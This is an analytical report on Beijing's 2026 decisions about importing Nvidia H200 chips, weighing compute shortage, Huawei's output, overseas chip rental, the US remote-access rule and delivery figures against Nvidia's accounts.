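In January 2026, a company that wanted to train a large model could not yet buy the 950DT, and the 950PR was unsuited to training. The realistic Chinese option was the 910C. On paper, ten 910Cs have about the processing performance of eight H200s. The bigger problems were software and supply. Huawei was making the 910C with a dwindling stock of foreign memory, and Epoch AI estimates that this stock, with some smuggled memory, was enough for about 430,000 more chips.

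### What 400,000 chips would have added

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much total processing performance as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, so one H200 counts as one H100 on this measure.

Each H200 can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second, so 400,000 of them could perform 800 million trillion. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to about 1,760 million trillion. The chips approved in January would therefore provide about 45% as much computing power as everything Huawei would make in 2026, or between five and six months of its production. They represent less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the year.

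Estimates of Huawei's output differ. Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, said that the company planned to make as many as 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so this is enough for 800,000 chips, equivalent to about 640,000 H200s. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026. If shipments continue at the same rate, the year's total will fall between the two estimates.

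| Huawei's 2026 output | In H200s | 400,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, all chips | 880,000 | 45% |
| Epoch AI's estimate, without the 950PR | about 500,000 | about 80% |
| Bloomberg's reported plan, if all were 910Cs | about 640,000 | about 63% |

The middle row is probably the best guide to how much the H200s would have added for training. Half of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for one stage of inference. Excluding those, the H200s in the January approval nearly match the rest of Huawei's output. This comparison still overstates Huawei's usable computing power, because engineers usually get less of a chip's rated speed with CANN than with CUDA. It also leaves out the other Chinese chipmakers, whose combined output would make the H200s look less important. Huawei has to divide its chips among customers across China,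 whereas the 400,000 H200s would have gone to three companies.

The H200s could also have arrived sooner than extra Chinese-made chips. Asia Times reported that Nvidia had told Chinese customers it hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 before the Lunar New Year on 17 February. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to manufacture, against about three for similar chips at TSMC. If Beijing had ordered SMIC in January to make more Ascends, the first extra chips would have been ready around September.

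More factory capacity might not have helped even then. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had forecast that SMIC would soon be able to make enough silicon for Huawei's needs. According to Epoch AI, memory limits production in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out during the year. Officials who understood this in January had reason to expect Chinese training chips to stay scarce for some time.

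### Prices and orders during 2026

Buyers' behaviour after the approval also pointed to a shortage. Eight H200s cost over 1.75 million yuan on the grey market in December 2025, and prices rose after the January block. Resellers were soon asking about $330,000 (roughly 2.3 million yuan) for a server with eight, 50% more than the official price. That figure comes from a South China Morning Post report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. By the end of October, sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan for such a server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a source in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

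Beijing caused some of this increase. Its customs checks made smuggled H200s riskier to handle and harder to find, and it was holding up hundreds of thousands of legal ones in Hong Kong. Memory had also become more expensive worldwide, which would have raised server prices even without a Chinese shortage. The October price is therefore weak evidence of how short of compute China was in January. It does suggest that some buyers found Chinese chips a poor substitute, since they would otherwise have had no reason to pay so much for an H200.

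Companies were also trying to buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which suited them less well. Nvidia built it for powerful desktop computers, not large clusters in data centres, but it could lawfully be exported to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 October carried by BNN Bloomberg. At about $11,400 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million.

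These orders probably exaggerate what the companies needed. One source said Nvidia had warned its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and a later report put the share at about 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. A company that expects to get a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs.

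Even so, the orders suggest that the shortage extended beyond training the largest models. Companies were unlikely to want millions of workstation cards for that, so they probably meant to use most of them for inference and smaller training jobs, for which Chinese chips were supposed to be good enough.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country and controlling them over the internet. This works well for training, because the data centre doesn't need to be near the model's users. A company could send its data to Malaysia, train a model there for two months and copy it back to China.

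American export rules allowed a Chinese company to rent Blackwell chips from a foreign data centre, but nobody could sell it the same chips without a licence. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a rule that the bureau restated in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

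Some of the companies that wanted the H200 seem to have used this route. The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He called this a breach of American export rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

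Overseas rental weakens the argument that Beijing had to approve the H200 in January because China needed the chips. Officials could keep the H200 out without stopping Chinese companies from training large models, because some of these companies were using better Nvidia chips abroad. How much this helped depends on how much compute they rented, which they do not publish. Rental was also less secure than importing, because a Chinese company can lose access to a rented chip in Malaysia if Washington later makes the data centre's owner choose between its Chinese customers and its American supplier, while an H200 already in Shanghai would keep working.

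### The American rule of 19 November

That risk became real ten months after the block, when a US Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding export controls through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's text specifically mentions the training of advanced models.

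The rule now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 has about 16,000 units (2,000 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 8 bits), so the limit is about 750 H200s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company can still rent enough for experiments or a modest service, but not for a large training run unless the bureau grants a licence.

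An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together. It also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later lets Chinese companies use them. Data centres already over the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

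Chinese developers expected the rule to delay new models. Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, might need a year or longer if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was already late with its next large model. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The source said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027.

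In theory, the rule should make Beijing more willing to import the H200, because refusing the chip now hurts Chinese companies more. But the rule came too late to have influenced either decision in January.

### If the need was so great, why so few chips?

If a leading model needs a cluster of 50,000 chips, the 400,000 H200s approved in January for three companies would fill eight such clusters. But in November AsiaOne's sources said that several major internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, and Beijing had yet to approve imports in large numbers. Ten thousand chips are useful for research and smaller models, but they would fill only a fifth of one such cluster.

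Washington caused part of the delay. MERICS reported that additional American security reviews had held up exports after the January approval. Those reviews do not explain the shortfall in November, when about 600,000 H200s had reached Hong Kong and were being held there pending Beijing's permission. On the measure used above, those chips equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Beijing would have let them in if computing power had been its first priority.

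Officials may have wanted to relieve only the worst of the shortage. In July, when Beijing was planning another limited round of purchases, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the plan was a "middle-ground solution". They thought it would ease the bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers developed better products (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. If he is right, a small quota will only delay the problem.

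Officials may also have seen some benefit in the shortage. Epoch AI says scarcity could help Huawei by forcing AI developers to get its Ascend chips working and find their faults. Large H200 imports would weaken that pressure, which is a form of the crowding-out argument. Epoch AI adds that this process is only beginning and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

The shortage may also have seemed less urgent to officials in Beijing than to the companies. Chinese developers kept releasing strong models during 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley in July. An official could reasonably take this as proof that China could manage without the H200. But if Kratsios was right, Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips in Thailand, so its success is weak evidence of what Chinese companies can do with the chips available in China.

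The 19 November rule should help show how much Beijing's caution depended on such overseas chips. If officials limited H200 imports because companies could train models abroad, they are likely to release more of the chips in Hong Kong as foreign data centres turn Chinese customers away. If they are still holding the chips back after February 2027 while Chinese models fall behind schedule, other aims must matter more to them than the shortage.

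## Why the position changed within two weeks

Protection, distrust, bargaining and need all gave Beijing reasons to block the H200 or let some in, but none changed enough between 13 and 28 January to explain why it did one and then the other. Companies may have pressed officials to relent, officials may have wanted to please Jensen Huang or Donald Trump, or agencies may have settled a disagreement. The policy may also never have changed, and the block and the approval may have been two steps towards the same goal.

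### Ten days or fewer

The change came sooner than the Reuters report of 28 January suggests. Bloomberg reported on 23 January, in a story that Advisor Perspectives republished, that regulators had "recently" granted approval in principle. If officials changed course after the meetings of 13 January, they did so within ten days.

Chinese officials may have been preparing to allow some sales even earlier. On 15 January, Nikkei Asia reported that the central government was drafting rules on how many advanced chips companies could buy from foreign makers. According to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026), the rules would probably limit the total volume but permit some Nvidia sales. Nikkei Asia cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. If the report was right, officials were writing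 terms for H200 purchases two days after telling companies not to make them, and had probably begun before the block.

### Huang's visit

One of Reuters' sources said Beijing gave the approvals during Huang's visit to China. An earlier version of the story, which TRT World published as *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), attributed this to "the sources". The news site Domino Theory presented the approval as the culmination of Huang's lobbying in both countries.

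Geopolitechs' *Nvidia's CEO's First China Trip in 2026* (2026) collects sightings of Jensen Huang, and TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang visits China, inspects new Shanghai office* (2026) gives the date he reached Beijing.

| Date | Huang | Reports about the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | At the World Economic Forum in Davos | |
| 23 January | Reaches Shanghai in the afternoon | Bloomberg: approval in principle, granted "recently" |
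| 25 January | Reaches Beijing | |
| 27 January | In Shenzhen | |
| 28 January | Visits Nvidia's Shenzhen office | Reuters: approval of more than 400,000 chips |
| 29 January | Lands in Taipei at 1 p.m. | MLex: approval of "several hundred thousand" chips |
| 30 January | | Reuters: conditional approval for DeepSeek |

Bloomberg was reporting the approval in principle by 10:40 p.m. in Shanghai on 23 January. Huang had landed that afternoon and gone first to Nvidia's new office, and he did not reach Beijing for another two days. It is very unlikely that he met regulators and persuaded them early enough for them to inform three companies before Bloomberg's sources heard about it.

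Jensen Huang's visit could have influenced the second step, from approval in principle to permission for a stated number of chips. Business Recorder reported that he said he had seen government officials, customers and partners, though he did not name them. He had met China's commerce minister the previous July, and the commerce ministry was one of the two ministries that granted the approvals. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explores Shanghai wet market* cites sources who believed he had come to resolve problems with chip sales.

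But Huang goes to China every January. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in Shanghai amid China regulatory headwinds* called the timing routine, and TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO celebrates Lunar New Year with employees* (2025) describes a trip to the same three cities that began on 19 January 2025. In 2026 he spent at least six of the last sixteen days of January in mainland China, so a decision made on a random day in that period would have had a better than one-in-three chance of falling during his visit.

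Huang's reaction is also evidence against the idea that the approval was a gesture to him. In Taipei he dismissed the Reuters report as "fake news", according to Focus Taiwan, and asked what purpose such misinformation served. Officials who approve a sale to please a visitor would normally tell him. Huang may have known and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing them before they had settled the terms, but he could have done that without calling the report false.

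### What Beijing approved

The approval of 28 January specified three buyers and a total, but left most terms open. Other companies were queuing for permission, and Reuters could not find out how many would get it or by what criteria. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* noted that the Wall Street Journal also reported the approval.

Officials may have taken the figure of 400,000 from the companies. On 23 January, officials had cleared the three companies to discuss how many chips they needed. In July, The Information reported a new limit of fewer than 200,000 chips, which it described as "less than half what the companies requested early this year" (quoted in Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms*, 2026). That implies the companies had requested roughly 400,000 or more, about the number that Beijing reportedly approved in January.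 If so, officials granted much of what the companies formally asked for, even though the approval covered only a fifth of the orders reported in December. The requests may have been smaller than the orders because a company has little to lose by telling Nvidia it wants many chips, but has to justify each one to a ministry.

DeepSeek's approval came with the same uncertainty. Two people told Reuters about it on 30 January, but Reuters did not report how many chips it covered. The Standard noted that DeepSeek was expected to launch V4 in mid-February, so any H200s it ordered under the approval would have come too late to train that model. DeepSeek could still have used them to run V4 for users or to train its successor.

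The most important unsettled condition was whether companies would have to buy a set share of Chinese chips with each H200 order, as officials had discussed. On 23 January, Bloomberg's sources said that Beijing would "encourage" such purchases as a condition of approval but had not set a number. On 29 January, MLex reported a fixed 70 to 30 ratio of Nvidia products to domestic chips. A day later, Reuters' sources said the conditions were still not final. MLex may have learned of a proposal that other officials had yet to accept, or some companies may have heard a firm figure before others.

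A 70:30 ratio would mean different things depending on how officials measured it:

| Measure | Chinese chips required with 400,000 H200s |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | about 171,000 |
| Money, at $27,000 per H200 | about $4.6 billion |
| Processing performance | about 214,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs |

If officials counted chips, a company could meet the quota by buying the cheapest ones. If they counted money, the quota would be worth more than a third of the $12 billion in AI chip revenue that Huawei projected for 2026. Alibaba could perhaps have filled its share with processors from its subsidiary T-Head. A quota would also change little for a company that already planned to buy that many Chinese chips for inference.

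Such a condition lets a government import chips while protecting its own industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes selective approvals and compulsory domestic purchases as ways for Beijing to limit the spread of American chips.

One of Reuters' sources already blamed restrictive licences for the lack of purchase orders, which is puzzling because officials had not settled the conditions. The source may have seen a draft, or may have meant the American licences, which also came with demanding conditions. Companies might also have hesitated to order chips worth billions of dollars before they knew how many Chinese chips they would have to buy with them.

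In March, Reuters described the January permission as "preliminary approval". A source at a Chinese company said Nvidia had told the company it could now place orders, but the source did not know whether Beijing had given final approval. Officials' position had therefore changed less by 28 January than the headlines suggested.

### Goodwill before Trump's trip

Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described the approval as a sign of a "nascent US-China rapprochement" before the visit Trump then planned for April. Trump had announced the H200 sales himself, so Chinese purchases would have let him claim a success. Beijing would also have given up little by approving them. Trivium China wrote that Trump could present the smaller round planned in July as a win while Beijing conceded little.

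However, Trump was already planning to visit when officials imposed the block. Goodwill would explain the change only if something had made it more valuable between 13 and 23 January, and no report identifies such an event. The same Semafor article quotes an expert in Taiwan who attributed the approval to the Chinese technology industry's "extreme hunger for high-quality computing power".

The choice of buyers was an odd way to please Washington. Domino Theory pointed out that Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of companies that work with the Chinese military, and that the Pentagon had moved to add Alibaba. DeepSeek was an even more awkward choice. The day Reuters reported the first approvals, it also reported a letter from a senior American lawmaker alleging that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used. The White House might have welcomed the sales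 anyway, but these buyers made the sales easier for its critics in Congress to attack.

Beijing did not present the approval as a friendly act either. Wang and Delach report that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was still describing American chip restrictions that month as part of a coercive technology policy.

### Pressure from the technology companies

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies had an early chance to influence the decision. At what The Information called emergency meetings in December, officials asked them about demand for the H200 and promised a decision after compiling their answers.

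China's technology giants seem to have made their case carefully. MERICS writes that they "cautiously signaled" their need for Nvidia chips because they knew the subject was politically sensitive. Such cautious lobbying would leave little public trace, so the lack of reported protests is weak evidence that the companies didn't protest.

Some companies may also have had money at risk. The Decoder repeated a report that Chinese server manufacturers had placed non-refundable H200 orders before the block, which would have given them an urgent reason to complain on 13 January. Nvidia denied the report and said it did not take payment for undelivered orders.

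The instruction to buy only when "necessary" also gave each company a reason to argue that its purchases were necessary. Over the next ten days, officials went from discussing exemptions for research to letting internet companies prepare large orders. Pressure from those companies is a plausible cause of the change, though no source describes what they said to officials during that time.

### Unfinished business between agencies

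The agencies involved in the January decisions may not have agreed. Two ministries approved the imports before the state planning agency had finished working on the conditions. A government with a settled policy would more likely have set the conditions first.

The agencies had also sent companies different messages in 2025. *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) reports that the industry ministry and other regulators asked companies why they needed the H20 instead of a domestic chip. The planning agency, however, wanted them to avoid Nvidia altogether. If it still held that view in January, letting it write the conditions could have been a compromise.

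The plan of 8 January left at least one difficult question open. It kept the H200 out of most state bodies, but Bloomberg noted that Alibaba and Baidu provide computing services to state companies and government agencies. An H200 that Alibaba bought for commercial use could end up processing a ministry's data. Even if officials all favoured limited imports, they could have spent weeks on this problem. In July, according to Trivium China, officials planned to let companies use the chip only for training and only on public data, which would largely solve it.

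All this evidence is indirect. Reuters' sources described a division of work rather than a dispute, and nobody has identified an agency that wanted a ban in January and lost. The customs instruction does not show that customs opposed the sales, because officers would have had to stop the chips until another agency approved them.

### The case that Beijing reversed nothing

On another view, Beijing had decided by early January to allow some H200 imports under supervision, and kept to that decision throughout. On this view, the block stopped companies from buying the chips on their own, and the approval then let them buy with official permission.

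Under this kind of approval system, a company applies to the government, says how many chips it wants and why, and accepts conditions in return for approval. Customs has to block the H200 by default and admit only approved shipments, because otherwise companies could skip the application and avoid any domestic quota. Until the government grants the first approval, no shipments can enter, so the system looks the same as a ban.

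The American timetable may explain why officials closed the border when they did. When the American rule appeared on 13 January, Beijing had no terms of its own ready. If officials had waited, companies could have committed themselves to purchases that the government would have had to cancel or accept. A severe warning that day would have given officials time to finish their own rules.

The word "necessary" in the instruction left room for approvals, and one source said exemptions for research and universities were under discussion, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

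Reports from before the block describe much the same policy as those from after it. On 9 December, Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that regulators were discussing ways to allow "limited access" to the H200. The Decoder's article of 7 January mentioned a possible domestic quota, as did reports on 23, 28 and 29 January. The strongest evidence is from 8 January, also before the block, when Bloomberg's sources forecast that Beijing would approve some commercial imports by the end of March. It reportedly did so three weeks after the forecast.

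Later practice is also consistent with this. In July, companies again had to state how many chips they wanted and why, The Straits Times reported. Trivium China called the July plan "the calibrated 'just enough' play we expected". Deliveries began in August under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

There are good reasons to doubt that the policy was so steady. The exemptions under discussion on 13 January were for research and universities, but the approval went to three internet companies for more than 400,000 chips. The Information gave university research only as an example of "special circumstances", so officials may have had other cases in mind from the start. But a company that heard that example is unlikely to have expected permission to buy 100,000 chips two weeks later.

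Parts makers with money at stake also took the block seriously. They reportedly stopped production, which they would have had less reason to do if they had expected approvals within two weeks. They were not in the meetings and may have misjudged Beijing's intentions, but Reuters, which had sources on both decisions, also called the approval "a shift in position".

The H20 case shows why the word "necessary" shouldn't be given too much weight. In August 2025, regulators asked companies to justify their orders for that chip, which could have been the start of a supervised channel, but Beijing kept the chip out. In mid-January, an official could have used the "necessary" instruction either to prepare for approvals or to refuse politely, and perhaps had not decided which. The word is also so vague that almost any outcome would fit it, which makes it too easy to say afterwards that the policy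 never changed.

The evidence best supports the view that officials intended from December to let in some H200s but changed their minds about how many to allow and who could buy them. The plan of 8 January allowed commercial purchases, the instruction of 13 January limited purchases to special cases, and the approval in principle had widened access again by 23 January.

### How the explanations fit together

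If Beijing never intended a ban, then Huang, Trump and the technology companies did not persuade it to drop one after 13 January, though they could still have affected the timing of the approval. Officials with an approval almost ready might have released it during Huang's stay, and Trump's planned visit might have given them another reason not to delay. These two motives are compatible, since both Huang and Trump wanted the sales.

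The agencies could have disagreed without Beijing's policy changing, but only if they were arguing about the terms of import. If one agency wanted to ban the H200 and prevailed on 13 January, the approval was a reversal. The reports of 8 and 15 January make this less likely, because they describe officials planning limited sales both before and after that date.

The January exemptions grew from research projects to large orders for internet companies. Pressure from those companies is a more convincing explanation for this growth than a gesture to Huang or Trump. Either gesture would have worked with far fewer chips, but Beijing reportedly approved close to the number the companies had requested.

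## How many chips arrived, and what that says about each explanation

By mid-May 2026, three and a half months after the January approval, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to China under the new American rule. A handful had arrived by mid-July, and ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August. In early November about 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong, and on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. Beijing's conduct over these months is better evidence of its motives than its conduct in January, because officials had to decide repeatedly what to do about chips that Washington had already cleared. But Washington caused part of the delay, and that part is not evidence of what Beijing wanted.

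### What Washington held up

In the weeks after the January approval, the US was at least partly responsible for the delay. MERICS reported that additional US security reviews held up exports. Nvidia said in March that it had licences for several customers. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story.

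Washington was therefore an obstacle for at most two months to a company that got its licence in March, and for more than three months to one that got it in May. Outsiders can't be more exact, because the department gave Congress its list of applications in confidence.

After mid-May, American licences no longer explain why so few chips arrived. In July the department approved more buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. The Financial Times reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), so ten such licences would cover up to a million chips.

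The American limit would have kept the three companies in the January approval below the 400,000 H200s that Beijing had reportedly approved, even if Beijing had let in every chip. The limit was 100,000 per company, so they could buy at most 300,000 between them.

| Period in 2026 | American export licences | Chinese import approvals | H200s delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Security reviews | Conditional, with terms unsettled | None |
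| March to mid-May | Several buyers, then about ten | Buyers unable to complete orders | None |
| Mid-May to mid-July | About ten buyers, then more | Plan for limited purchases in July | "Very few" |
| Mid-July to August | Up to 100,000 chips per company | Case by case | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| September to early November | No reported withdrawal | Small quantities only | About 10,000 each for several companies |

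### Did Beijing approve anything in January?

In April and May, Lutnick and Trump both said that Beijing was not letting Chinese companies buy the H200. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also said that Beijing "never let orders flow". But Reuters, Bloomberg and MLex had reported an approval in January.

Both accounts can be right if Beijing gave permission in two steps. Two ministries gave the January permission. To import any chips, a company also needed the state planning agency to approve that particular purchase, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese company whose employee spoke to Reuters in March apparently had the first permission but not the second.

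Beijing may instead have given a usable approval and then withdrawn it. The State Council's new supply-chain regulations, and the search for foreign dependencies that followed, would have given officials a reason to withdraw it. A withdrawn approval would have looked much like an unfinished one to Nvidia and American officials. In May, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", The Straits Times reported. Finance chiefs tend to be cautious about revenue they can't count on, but Kress was well placed to know whether Nvidia's customers could buy the chips.

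The January reports could also have been wrong, as Jensen Huang said at the time, but then several outlets would have had to make the same mistake.

In July, companies had to apply again, stating how many chips they wanted and why. This suggests that the January permission was not enough to import any chips, or no longer was. The January approval is therefore weaker evidence of an urgent need for compute than it first seemed. Officials were willing to consider large imports, but they did not allow them in the following months.

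### The July limits

On 8 July, The Information reported a plan for Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others to buy H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all. Feng reported that a source had confirmed the plan for limited purchases to the South China Morning Post, and companies would have to explain why they could not use a Chinese chip instead.

Even the full quota of 200,000 chips for all of China's leading AI companies would have been small. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, more than twice as many.

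The conditions on the imports are better evidence of Beijing's motives than the number of chips. According to AsiaOne, companies were to use the H200 for training and give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips were weakest in training but could compete in inference, so this condition favored Chinese chipmakers where they had a chance of winning sales. A government worried only about a shortage of compute would have had little reason to add it, since Chinese labs were short of computing power for inference as well as training.

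The same condition also makes sense if Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies again. If ByteDance runs its chatbot on Huawei chips, it can keep serving its users after a cut-off and would lose only some of its capacity to train the next model. The inference rule is therefore good evidence that the policy wasn't based on need alone, but it doesn't show whether officials were concerned about Huawei's sales or another American ban.

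The Information's two sources said soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade the authorities to ease the limits in July. No comparable report exists for January. Bloomberg attributed the earlier reluctance to the familiar concerns about Chinese chipmakers and cybersecurity.

The Chinese embassy in Washington made a rare comment on the affair but did not explain the limits. Asked about Chinese imports, its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technological and economic issues, a familiar complaint about American export policy.

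Six days after The Information's report, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China so far. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Kessler was referring to shipments under American licences, which exclude smuggled chips. His statement implies that hardly any licensed H200s were among the 678,000 AI chips that, by IDC's puzzling estimate, Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year.

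### Ten thousand each, and the rest in Hong Kong

In August the Financial Times reported the first sizeable deliveries. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, a tenth of what their American licences allowed, and a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. Regulators had told companies they could send chips to Hong Kong. Hong Kong has its own customs system, so goods there have not yet entered the mainland.

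According to Deccan Chronicle's account of the story, Beijing wanted the rest of the chips kept off the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers. This is one of the most direct reports of a motive, but it relies on two people with knowledge of the matter, and it is unclear whether regulators told companies this or the sources inferred it.

Sending the chips to Hong Kong protects Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei only if companies can't use most of them there. If Tencent trains a model on 90,000 H200s, it needs the same number of Huawei chips whether the H200s are in Hong Kong or Shenzhen, and its engineers write just as much code for CUDA. Companies may have been unable to use most of the chips, because Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not power them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's specifications, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting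 cooling and the rest of the servers.

Idle chips in Hong Kong could also serve as a reserve. Beijing could keep demand for Chinese chips high for now and admit the H200s quickly if Washington stopped sales or Chinese factories fell behind. This would suit a government that wanted to protect its chipmakers and feared an American cut-off. But no source has reported such a plan, and it would work only if Chinese companies owned the chips, because Nvidia could sell its own stock elsewhere.

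The 600,000 figure comes from a Reuters story of 6 November, which AsiaOne carried. Two people gave the size of the stockpile, but only one gave the figure of about 10,000 chips each for several internet companies. Three said small quantities had also travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Reports in August and November both mentioned about 10,000 chips per company, which suggests that Beijing was allowing each buyer one batch of that size. If four companies had each received a batch, the mainland would have received 40,000 H200s through official channels. If all ten or so companies with American licences had received one, the total would have been about 100,000, still only a quarter of the number approved in January.

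### Checking the reports against Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these anonymous reports. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October (quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At $27,000 a chip, the price reported in December 2025, that would be about 89,000 H200s. Very few had shipped by mid-July, so this quarter probably contains nearly all of Nvidia's licensed sales to China for the year.

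| | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, August | about 20,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| July plan | possibly under 200,000 | under $5.4 billion |
| January approval | over 400,000 | over $10.8 billion |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

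The price is the weakest part of this calculation. If Nvidia had added the full 25% American tariff, each chip would have cost $33,750 and the sales would come to about 71,000 chips, still well above the reported deliveries and far below the reported stockpile.

The sales far exceed the deliveries. Even if five companies had received 10,000 chips each, about 39,000 of the 89,000 would be unaccounted for. Nine such companies would roughly account for the total, but Reuters' source said only "several". Chinese companies may also have bought chips and left them in Hong Kong, as regulators had reportedly said they could. Nvidia might then have counted the chips as sales to China although they never reached the mainland. Or the $2.4 billion may include other equipment, since "Hopper data centre products" is a broader category than the H200. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations, but the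 Hong Kong one has the most support because it follows from what the Financial Times reported in August.

The gap between the sales and the Hong Kong stockpile is much larger and harder to explain. If Chinese companies had bought all 600,000 chips during the quarter, Nvidia would have taken in about $16 billion, or 15% of the $107.6 billion of data centre revenue it reported. The companies could have bought them after 25 October, but Kress said Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China.

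So Nvidia had probably not sold most of the chips, if there were that many. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia could have stored chips in Hong Kong without recording any revenue. In August it reportedly held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which may have included many of the same chips.

This account has two problems. Nvidia would have paid about $4 billion in non-refundable American tariffs on 600,000 chips, a large risk to take without firm buyers. The chips would also have had to arrive quickly, at more than 35,000 a week, if Kessler was right that almost none had reached Hong Kong by 14 July.

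The two sources may have overestimated the stockpile, or counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Hong Kong but not yet sent. American customs receipts would be a good independent check, because sales of $2.4 billion imply about $600 million in tariffs, while 600,000 chips imply about $4 billion in tariffs.

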